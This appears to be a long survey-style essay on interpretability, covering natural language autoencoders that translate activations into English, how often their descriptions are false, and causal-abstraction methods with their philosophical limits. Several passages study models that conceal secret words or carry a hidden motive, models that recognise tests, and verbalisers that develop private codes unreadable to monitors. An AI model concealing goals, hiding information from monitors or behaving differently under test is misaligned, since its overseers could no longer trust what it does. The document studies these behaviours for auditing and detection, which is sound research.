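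Some newer methods try to combine the two. *CoTS* (2026) adjusts at every step how strongly the model commits to one token or keeps a blend of alternatives, then writes the final answer in ordinary tokens. It needs no extra training and beat ordinary written reasoning overall. On Qwen3.5-9B, it averaged 81.5%, 3.4 percentage points above the best competing method that used vectors. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) keeps every step discrete but allows tokens that aren't words, and suggests that this can be as efficient as using vectors.

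Accuracy doesn't show whether a model uses the content of its intermediate steps. *CALR* (2026) tested this in two systems trained on images of written reasoning. In the system that used vectors, deleting them cut accuracy from 43% to 1%, but replacing them with vectors from a different problem left accuracy at 42%. The model needed some vectors to be present but hardly used the information in them about the problem. In the system that used discrete codes, accuracy stayed between 51% and 53% whether the researchers swapped, randomised or deleted the codes. It fell to 1% only when they removed the question from the part of the system that gave the answer, so that part had evidently been using the question, not the codes.

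## Translating activations into English and back

A codebook turns activations into discrete symbols, but someone still has to work out what each code means. English words already have meanings, so they would make a more convenient code. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. This pair, called a natural language autoencoder, is a fairly direct test of whether a vector can be converted into readable symbols and back.

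### The verbaliser and the reconstructor

The verbaliser begins as a complete copy of the model under study. Its prompt is a request to describe a vector, with a placeholder token whose embedding the program replaces with the activation. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages, under 500 tokens in all. The reconstructor begins as a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, about two-thirds of the way through the model. It reads the passages, and a learned linear map turns its last activation into an estimate of the original.

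If *h* is the activation, *z* the description and AR(*z*) the reconstructor's estimate, training minimises the average of

‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

The program first scales every activation to length 1. An estimate of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the scaled activation therefore has a squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. Scaling removes the activation's original length, which can't be recovered from the description, so the method isn't meant to reconstruct activations exactly.

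Plain copies of the model can't do this. The verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a word's embedding, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore gave both models some initial training. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise what a language model would have to be "thinking about" to predict the next words. For a text about Korean history that broke off at "the Annals of the Jos", Claude's summary included the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. Claude saw only the texts, not the activations, so its summaries were guesses. The verbaliser learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activations from the summaries. This brought the fraction of variance explained to about 0.3–0.4.

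The two models then train together. Each step adjusts the reconstructor's weights to bring its estimate closer to the original activation. The verbaliser's output is discrete, so gradients can't pass through it, as with a codebook, and it is trained with reinforcement learning instead. In the versions for openly available models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of one activation, the reconstructor turns each into a vector, and training makes the descriptions with smaller reconstruction errors more probable.

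This reward does not require readable English. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the score rose, which was another reason for using the warm start. The researchers also added a penalty that grows as the verbaliser's token probabilities move away from their values after the warm start.

The finished autoencoders explained 0.6–0.8 of the variance. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised this score by roughly the same amount. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.75 on three smaller models, with descriptions of at most 150 tokens. That is more than 150 tokens could achieve for vectors of similar size with equal variance in every direction, so the reconstructor must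 be exploiting the uneven variance of real activations.

### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

To find out whether the descriptions had any connection with the model's behaviour, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit many times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then put both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results, Δ, to the real activation:

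new *h* = *h* + α‖*h*‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

When α was 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers reported a success rate of roughly 50%. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This edit, like the one that changed a spy into an astronaut, keeps whatever parts of the original activation the description left out. A harder test replaces the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. It consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, but with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier research had found that the model plans rhymes.

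The edited description repeated the word "mouse" many times, so the added vector might only have promoted that word. Another edit avoids this problem. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a prompt containing a formula that rewarded even numbers and a user's request for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference, odd answers became more common, and a random vector had less effect. However, the model's tendency to give even numbers changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

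### How much of the text is false

The descriptions contain many false statements. In one example from Lek and colleagues, a text gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gives three other names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The last two surnames look a little like Grizzell.

As here, the errors tend to be close to the truth. For Opus 4.6, the source text supported about 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims naming a person or thing, and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, while the quality of the writing declined.

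Lek and colleagues tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic has released for other companies' models. One test split each description into separate claims and compared them with the source text. In other tests, a language model saw only the description and either answered questions about features of the source text, such as its topic and tense, or picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

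| Model described | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Questions answered correctly | Continuation picked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

So a description can be mostly false and still very informative. The first column is somewhat harsh because it treats any claim that the text doesn't state or imply as unsupported, even a correct remark about the model's own processing.

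When Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders, errors and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved, but so did the amount of specific information. They compared descriptions of closely related texts that differed in one relevant respect, as "Alice lent Bob a book" differs from "Bob lent Alice a book". After the warm start, a reader model assigned the correct answer about two to three times as much probability when given the right text's description as when given the other's. A few hundred training steps later, it assigned about 3 to 11 times as much. This is a useful test of structure because a description that only listed the concepts present couldn't distinguish Alice's loan from Bob's. However, the averages also include pairs that differ in other ways.

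### Whether meaning or wording carries the information

False text could still be informative if the verbaliser and reconstructor shared a private code, using words in ways that no reader could guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had an unrelated model reword the descriptions from one released autoencoder. The rewording harmed reconstruction only 2.1% as much as substituting the description of a different activation.

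The reconstructor relies on meaning, but mostly on the general meaning. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that the score for the Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder survived paraphrase but collapsed when he masked the content words. He then changed 1,517 specific claims to something false, one at a time, and the reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. The true share is probably higher, because in a control his method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

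Private codes are still possible. Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial stories and market scenes, where he knew exactly what each activation could contain. With standard training, a private code developed in all five runs. The verbaliser used false words that its own reconstructor relied on but a separately trained one mostly ignored. The released autoencoders passed the paraphrase tests, but the training method doesn't guarantee that others will.

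### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, think the problem is more basic than factual errors. A good reconstruction shows that a text identifies the activation, but not that the text's claims about the activation are true. Suppose a text describes an activation as occurring at words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would give much the same score.

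The rabbit edit seems to count against this, since changing the words about the plan changed the vector and then the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new words picked out a different region of activation space, and that researchers learned what this region does from the model's behaviour, not from the reconstruction score. They seem to be right, because if the verbaliser always wrote "social class" when the model was softening bad news, the reconstructor would learn to map that phrase to those activations and would reconstruct them just as well. The words are as arbitrary for the reconstructor as Harnad's strokes were for his symbol system. The warm start and the penalty keep them close to their ordinary meanings.

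An experiment in the summer of 2026, which Lek and colleagues also discuss, came close to this imaginary case. Researchers asked Claude to write warm-start summaries that were related to the text but false, and used them to train an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. It explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for one trained on normal summaries. Only 0.7% of its claims were true of the text. The figure for the normal version was 7.6%, down from 21% at the end of the warm start.

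Even the false summaries usually quoted the last words of the text correctly and kept roughly to its subject. An autoencoder whose warm start used only the passage about the last token reached 0.67, so that passage may account for most of the score. Training also removed some kinds of nonsense. When the researchers ended every summary with a demand that Carthage be destroyed, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

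Denamganaï more directly measured the difference between identifying an activation and describing it. For activations from 40 conversations, he used the reconstructor to turn competing descriptions into vectors and checked which was closest to the real activation. The activation's own description was closer than those of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It was closer than a copy of itself with one claim made false in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points, so this isn't clearly better than guessing.

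The second test is small, and it treated the verbaliser's description as the true one, although such descriptions usually contain errors. It also covered only claims about the conversation, which anyone can check. Claims about what the model is planning or believes are harder to check, and they are the main reason for wanting such a tool.

### Useful content that fades with training

A better score can even come with less useful descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained several versions for Qwen3-8B and tested them repeatedly. In one test, Qwen had to answer a mathematics problem without written working, and a judge checked whether the description of its activation just before the answer mentioned a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula. In another, the descriptions had to reveal which of three periods between 1700 and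 1920 a piece of prose came from.

Both scores rose sharply in the first 100 training steps and then declined, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help rebuild the vector take the place of details that would be more useful to a reader. However, the descriptions kept getting better at revealing a secret word that a model had been trained to conceal.

The same study contains some of the best evidence that the descriptions reveal more than a reader could get from the text. Qwen was better at identifying a writer's age group, native language or historical period from descriptions of its own activations than from the writing itself, for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. But its verbaliser was trained on summaries by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and may have learned some of this skill from them. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025)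 raised a similar question about such methods in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, which Lek and colleagues cite as showing that descriptions can reflect the verbaliser's existing knowledge.

### Adding and subtracting activations

If a verbaliser reads the content of a vector, it should also work on vectors that no text produced. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on the four released autoencoders with sums like "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which should give "queen". They added the activations for two words, subtracted the activation for a third, and had the verbaliser describe the result. Across about 30,000 combinations, 80–87% of descriptions named the expected fourth word. One of the added words appeared in 27–34% of descriptions and the other in 45–78%,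 while the subtracted word almost never appeared.

One of the added words might have suggested the answer by itself, so the researchers looked only at cases where the description of the third word alone never mentioned the target. The combined vector still led to the target 77–82% of the time. This is good evidence that the verbaliser responds to directions in the vector, but it doesn't show that the verbaliser can read sentence structure, because the sums contain no information about who did what to whom.

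Blasi Núñez and colleagues also subtracted each model's activations from those of 20 copies, each further trained to conceal a different secret word. The descriptions of the differences revealed the word for most copies, even at positions before the user's message, where nothing in the prompt could have given a hint. After additional training on such differences, the Qwen autoencoder named words it hadn't trained on 35.8% of the time, up from 9.2%. The rate for Gemma-3-12B rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

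The method did less well on three models that had learned harmful behaviour from training on narrow material, such as bad medical advice. Each method was scored from 1 to 5 on how well it identified what the training was about. Natural language autoencoders averaged 2.67, while the best existing method averaged 3.55 and an agent that could only talk to the models averaged 1.80. Many descriptions began with comments on genre and format, which the grader mistook for the main finding.

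### Checking the claims another way

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat reconstruction as proof. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement for general readers, presents the method as turning Claude's "thoughts" into text, but advises reading the descriptions for themes and checking findings by other means. In one case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language.

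In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without comment. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. A separate method, which traces how sparse autoencoder features influence an output, supported this account.

The descriptions can also help an investigator discover things they haven't been told. In a test with a version of Haiku 3.5 that had a hidden motive, an AI auditor identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% without one. In both cases, the auditor did not use the data that had created the motive.

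Šekrst and Geld accept these cases, but point out that independent checks are hardest to get where the tool matters most. For example, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. That supports the claim that something in the activations differs between tests and normal use, but it could be either a belief about being tested or a response to artificial-looking prompts.

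The proposed remedy is to use the reconstructor for experiments. A researcher would edit a claim about what a state does, add the resulting change in the reconstruction to the activation, and check whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction at all, the researcher should mark the claim as unverified.

### Rewarding true descriptions

The other reply is to change the training. Bazzani and Mossing added a judge that rewarded true claims about the text and its likely continuation, and penalised false ones. Using the judge throughout training reduced the number of false claims in the verbaliser's descriptions, but mainly by making them vague. For example, an announcement of a Korean language event became an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". Using the judge only for the last 50 steps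 made the claims substantially more accurate without much vagueness. The one clear drawback was that the descriptions became less likely to mention concepts the researchers had added to the activations.

Dingeto instead trains the model under study to keep chosen facts where a simple classifier can find them. On a small language model, Pythia-160M, the classifier could then tell true claims about those facts from false ones very reliably. The method can only check claims about facts chosen in advance, and it requires further training of the model.

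Lek and colleagues change the reconstruction reward because it gives no credit for some true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be [1, 0], [−1, 0], [0, 1] or [0, −1]. A description that correctly calls it horizontal rules out two of the four. But the remaining two average to [0, 0], so the expected squared error of the best single guess of length 1 is 2, the same as with no description. Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text, and rewards the verbaliser when the text helps to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between [1, 0] and [0, 1], the word "horizontal" indicates that the original was [1, 0].

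The new reward reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims relative to the paper's own autoencoders trained in the usual way. The share fell from 83.7% to 71.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 77.8% to 60.8% for Gemma-3-12B, and from 81.3% to 72.8% for Apertus-v1.5-8B. The descriptions remained about as informative, but the text still didn't support most of their claims.

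## Whether a symbolic description is the network's own

An English description can allow an accurate reconstruction of an activation and still be wrong about what the network is doing. Other methods of finding symbols in vectors have a similar weakness. They require fitting a conversion between vectors and symbols, and the symbols might come from that conversion instead of the network.

### What a probe can find

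Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews the shortcomings of probes, which are classifiers that predict a property, such as the subject of a sentence, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that an activation contains the information. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the information may be left over from earlier processing and that later layers may never use it.

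*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example: an ordinary language model with one unit added to a layer. The unit is −1 when the subject is masculine and 1 when it is feminine, and it has no connections to later layers. The model's output is therefore exactly the same as before, yet a probe could read the subject's gender perfectly from the added unit.

A powerful probe may also compute much of the symbolic description itself, rather than extract it from the network. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) asks how far a more complex probe still relies on the original model. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem strengthens this worry because it implies that a strong enough probe could in principle work out any property of a prompt, even from an untrained network.

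One remedy is to remove the information and see whether the network performs worse. Researchers did this with a method called amnesic probing and found that language modelling depends on part-of-speech information.

### Swapping a carry between two sums

A more precise test changes a value instead of removing it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out the theory behind this test in *Causal Abstraction*. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part of the network.

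*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, includes an algorithm for adding two-digit numbers. The algorithm adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and sets a carry to 1 if the ones digits sum to more than 9. For 27 + 64, the ones digits sum to 11, so the last digit of the answer is 1 and the carry is 1. The tens digits sum to 8, and adding the carry gives 9, so the answer is 91.

An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on one sum but gives a variable the value it has in another. In 18 + 11 the carry is 0. If we put that 0 into 27 + 64, the algorithm answers 81. We then run the network on both sums, copy the part of the activation that supposedly holds the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, and let the network finish. If it also answers 81, the two agree. Here are four swaps, with invented answers for the network:

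| Sum | Carry taken from | Algorithm's answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 | 18 + 11 (carry 0) | 81 | 81 |
| 18 + 11 | 27 + 64 (carry 1) | 39 | 39 |
| 35 + 12 | 46 + 27 (carry 1) | 57 | 57 |
| 52 + 29 | 13 + 24 (carry 0) | 71 | 81 |

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps in which they agree, here 75%.

A network is unlikely to store the carry in a single unit. Researchers therefore rewrite the activation in new coordinates, swap one or more of the coordinates, and convert the result back. The function that rewrites the activation, called the alignment map, must be invertible. In the standard method, distributed alignment search, the map is a rotation. Training adjusts the rotation, but not the network, to make the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible.

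This lets the analyst's own ideas influence the description. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) points out that the target answers come from an algorithm that somebody wrote before studying the network. The paper's method doesn't need those answers, but the analyst still has to specify which answers the variable can produce and which one a swap should yield.

Interventions can still expose mistakes that ordinary testing misses. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes small networks that learned a task with handwritten digits. Their accuracy on new images of the usual kind could not show how they worked, and the algorithm they were supposed to have learned gave wrong predictions for 52% of a set of interventions.

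### A map that does the work itself

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that interventions are not enough if the alignment map can be any invertible function. In that case, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five assumptions:

1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, as is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs have different activations at every layer.
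3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answers.

In the proof, the map does the algorithm's calculations, so the network itself might never have calculated a carry. Since 27 + 64 has its own activation, the map can in effect identify the sum from its activation, calculate the carry, and store it in one coordinate. After a swap, the map converts the new coordinates into an activation that makes the network answer 81, which the third assumption guarantees exists.

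The theorem doesn't establish that such a map can be learned from examples, so the researchers tried to learn one, using reversible neural networks as maps. In one task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to output whether the pairs were alike, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or in neither. Rotations worked well in the early layers and much worse in the third, which seemed to show where the network stored the results of its two comparisons. With the more powerful maps, agreement was nearly perfect in every layer, so the results no longer gave this evidence of location. The most complex map even reached over 80% agreement on a network with random weights.

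In a typical prompt for the language models, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". The algorithm has a single variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Agreement with the algorithm reached 100% even for models with random weights, which can't do the task.

The theorem doesn't cover those models, because it assumes that the network gives the right answers. They are separate evidence, and in one way more worrying. A random network has learned nothing about who gives mangoes to whom, so the skill must have come from training the map. However, in the task with pairs, no map could match the network to an algorithm that stored a copy of the first item, and agreement stayed at around 50%.

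### Limiting the map

An obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In a model with 410 million parameters, agreement under a linear map rose during training roughly as the model got better at the task, while an eight-layer map gave nearly 100% agreement from the start. This makes the linear map look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't formally justify that intuition. Allowing only linear maps could also miss a real variable that the network encodes nonlinearly.

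Linear maps can invent variables too, which is the main result of *Parasite Features*. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is the unconnected gender unit. The second determines the verb, so that the network writes "are" if it is positive and "is" if it is negative. "Man" is [−1, −1] and "woman" is [1, −1], since both are singular. Let the alignment map turn [*x*, *y*] into [*x*, *x* − *y*]:

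| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| "Man" in the new coordinates | [−1, 0] |
| "Woman" in the new coordinates | [1, 2] |
| "Man" with the first coordinate of "woman" | [1, 0] |
| Converted back | [1, 1] |

The second number is now positive, so the network writes "are". The network never uses the gender unit, but it looks as if it has a rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs.

The researchers found the same false rule in a real language model, Pythia-1B, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They then looked for the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets 99.1% of two-digit sums right. Rotations failed to find it. The more flexible maps succeeded, but removing the two directions they found reduced accuracy only to 98.8%. The same method could also make the "carry" change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10, with at least 96.6% agreement. A carry that adds 7 is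 implausible, so this is good evidence that the map was connecting things that the model keeps separate. Llama could still have a carry that is encoded nonlinearly.

DISCOVER's edits seem less vulnerable to this problem because DISCOVER fits its formula to the activations rather than to the answers the edits are supposed to produce.

Another reply is to prefer the simplest description, but there may not be a single simplest one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites work in which researchers kept only the smallest explanations that reproduced the network's behaviour and were still left with many incompatible ones. It also gives an example in which a symmetry of the network exchanges the two smallest explanations, so no preference that respects the symmetry could choose between them. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), researchers still have no principled,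 general way to measure the simplicity of a network's computational parts.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply to the theorem. They allow that a network implements any algorithm that matches it under some map, because the map gives real control over the network. But they deny that every such match is explanatory. A good explanation should predict what happens with inputs that weren't used to find it. For example, if a child can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces, and we think she is using a general rule about sameness, we should expect her to manage arrows as well.

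This is the most convincing of the three replies, and it deals with at least some of the maps that worked on language models. When the test sentences used new names, agreement was low. But a parasite feature can pass such a test. In one experiment, a linear map made the topic of a short review (food or entertainment) control whether Llama called the review positive or negative. The map also worked on nouns and adjectives absent from its training data, where it made the intended label 37 times more probable relative to the other on average. Testing on new words is therefore not enough, and it also matters whether the network performs worse without the supposed variable.

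Other work offers partial safeguards. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) sorts inputs into groups within which swaps work in both directions, which shows where a description holds instead of giving one average score. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends checks that include changing several variables at once, but notes that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, suggest limiting claims based on an intervention to its effect on some measure of behaviour over a set of prompts, unless there is more evidence.

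### Rocks, cats and mice

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this problem in 1988, when he argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains that his argument allows any grouping of the system's physical states, so even a rock passes through the right sequence. Kolen's objection to automata extracted from networks was similar. David Chalmers replied to Putnam that a real implementation needs separate parts with the right causal relations, including those that would have held in other circumstances. Geiger and colleagues consider the 2025 theorem a stronger version of Putnam's argument, because under a contrived map even the network's responses to interventions match the algorithm's.

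These arguments concern what a system computes, but an older one bears on what its terms refer to. Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the physical world, not the things that have this structure. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman replied that any large enough collection of things has any structure you like, because we can always pair the things in the required pattern and call the set of pairs a relation. Saying only that the world has a certain structure therefore tells us almost nothing about it except how many things it contains.

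Putnam later used a similar argument about language. Suppose there are three animals, and Rex chases Felix, who chases Mo. We can shuffle what the names refer to, as long as we change "chases" to match:

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rex | the dog | the cat |
| Felix | the cat | the mouse |
| Mo | the mouse | the dog |
| chases | dog–cat, cat–mouse | cat–mouse, mouse–dog |

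"Rex chases Felix" and "Felix chases Mo" are true under both interpretations, and the other seven sentences of this form are false under both. We therefore can't determine whether "Rex" refers to the dog or the cat from knowing which sentences are true and how they follow from one another. There are six such interpretations for three animals, and *n*! for *n* objects.

This is a problem for the view that vectors refer to things just by having the right relations to one another. Matching word vectors with image vectors can avoid the problem, but only because both sets already have similarities to compare. For things in the world, there must be some reason why chasing counts as a relation and an arbitrary list of pairs does not. The philosopher David Lewis thought that some relations are more natural than others, and that words tend to refer to the natural ones. Favoring natural relations is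 similar to allowing only linear maps, and it also needs a justification.

Causal theories of reference add a causal connection between a word and the thing it refers to. "Rex" refers to the dog because somebody gave the dog that name and others learned it from them. Putnam objected that we could reinterpret the word "cause" too. Lewis replied that the theory requires the dog to *be* the cause, however we interpret the word. Lewis's reply seems right, and it suggests testing a network with a camera by removing the dog and seeing whether the vector changes. But the light from the dog and the image on the sensor are also causes of the vector, so a causal link alone doesn't determine which of the three the vector is about.

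Checking which internal states the network uses can narrow down which symbolic descriptions are its own. Much like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Geiger and colleagues require that, to count as a representation, a state carry information, that the system use that information, and that the state can be wrong. The gender unit fails because the network never uses it. The possibility of error is harder to establish. If a network answers 81 instead of 91 to 27 + 64, we could say that its carry misrepresented the ones digits. But an algorithm whose carry is 0 for that one sum would describe the network perfectly, and under that description the network has misrepresented nothing.

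We can call the answer a mistake only if we prefer the less accurate description. Geiger and colleagues suggest that this preference could be reasonable if the larger system treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it, or if the simpler algorithm predicts more. On selection-history accounts like Coelho Mollo and Millière's, the justification instead comes from the function for which training preserved the state.

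Geiger and colleagues also start from inputs and outputs that already have meanings, and deliberately set aside the question of where those meanings come from, which was Harnad's problem.
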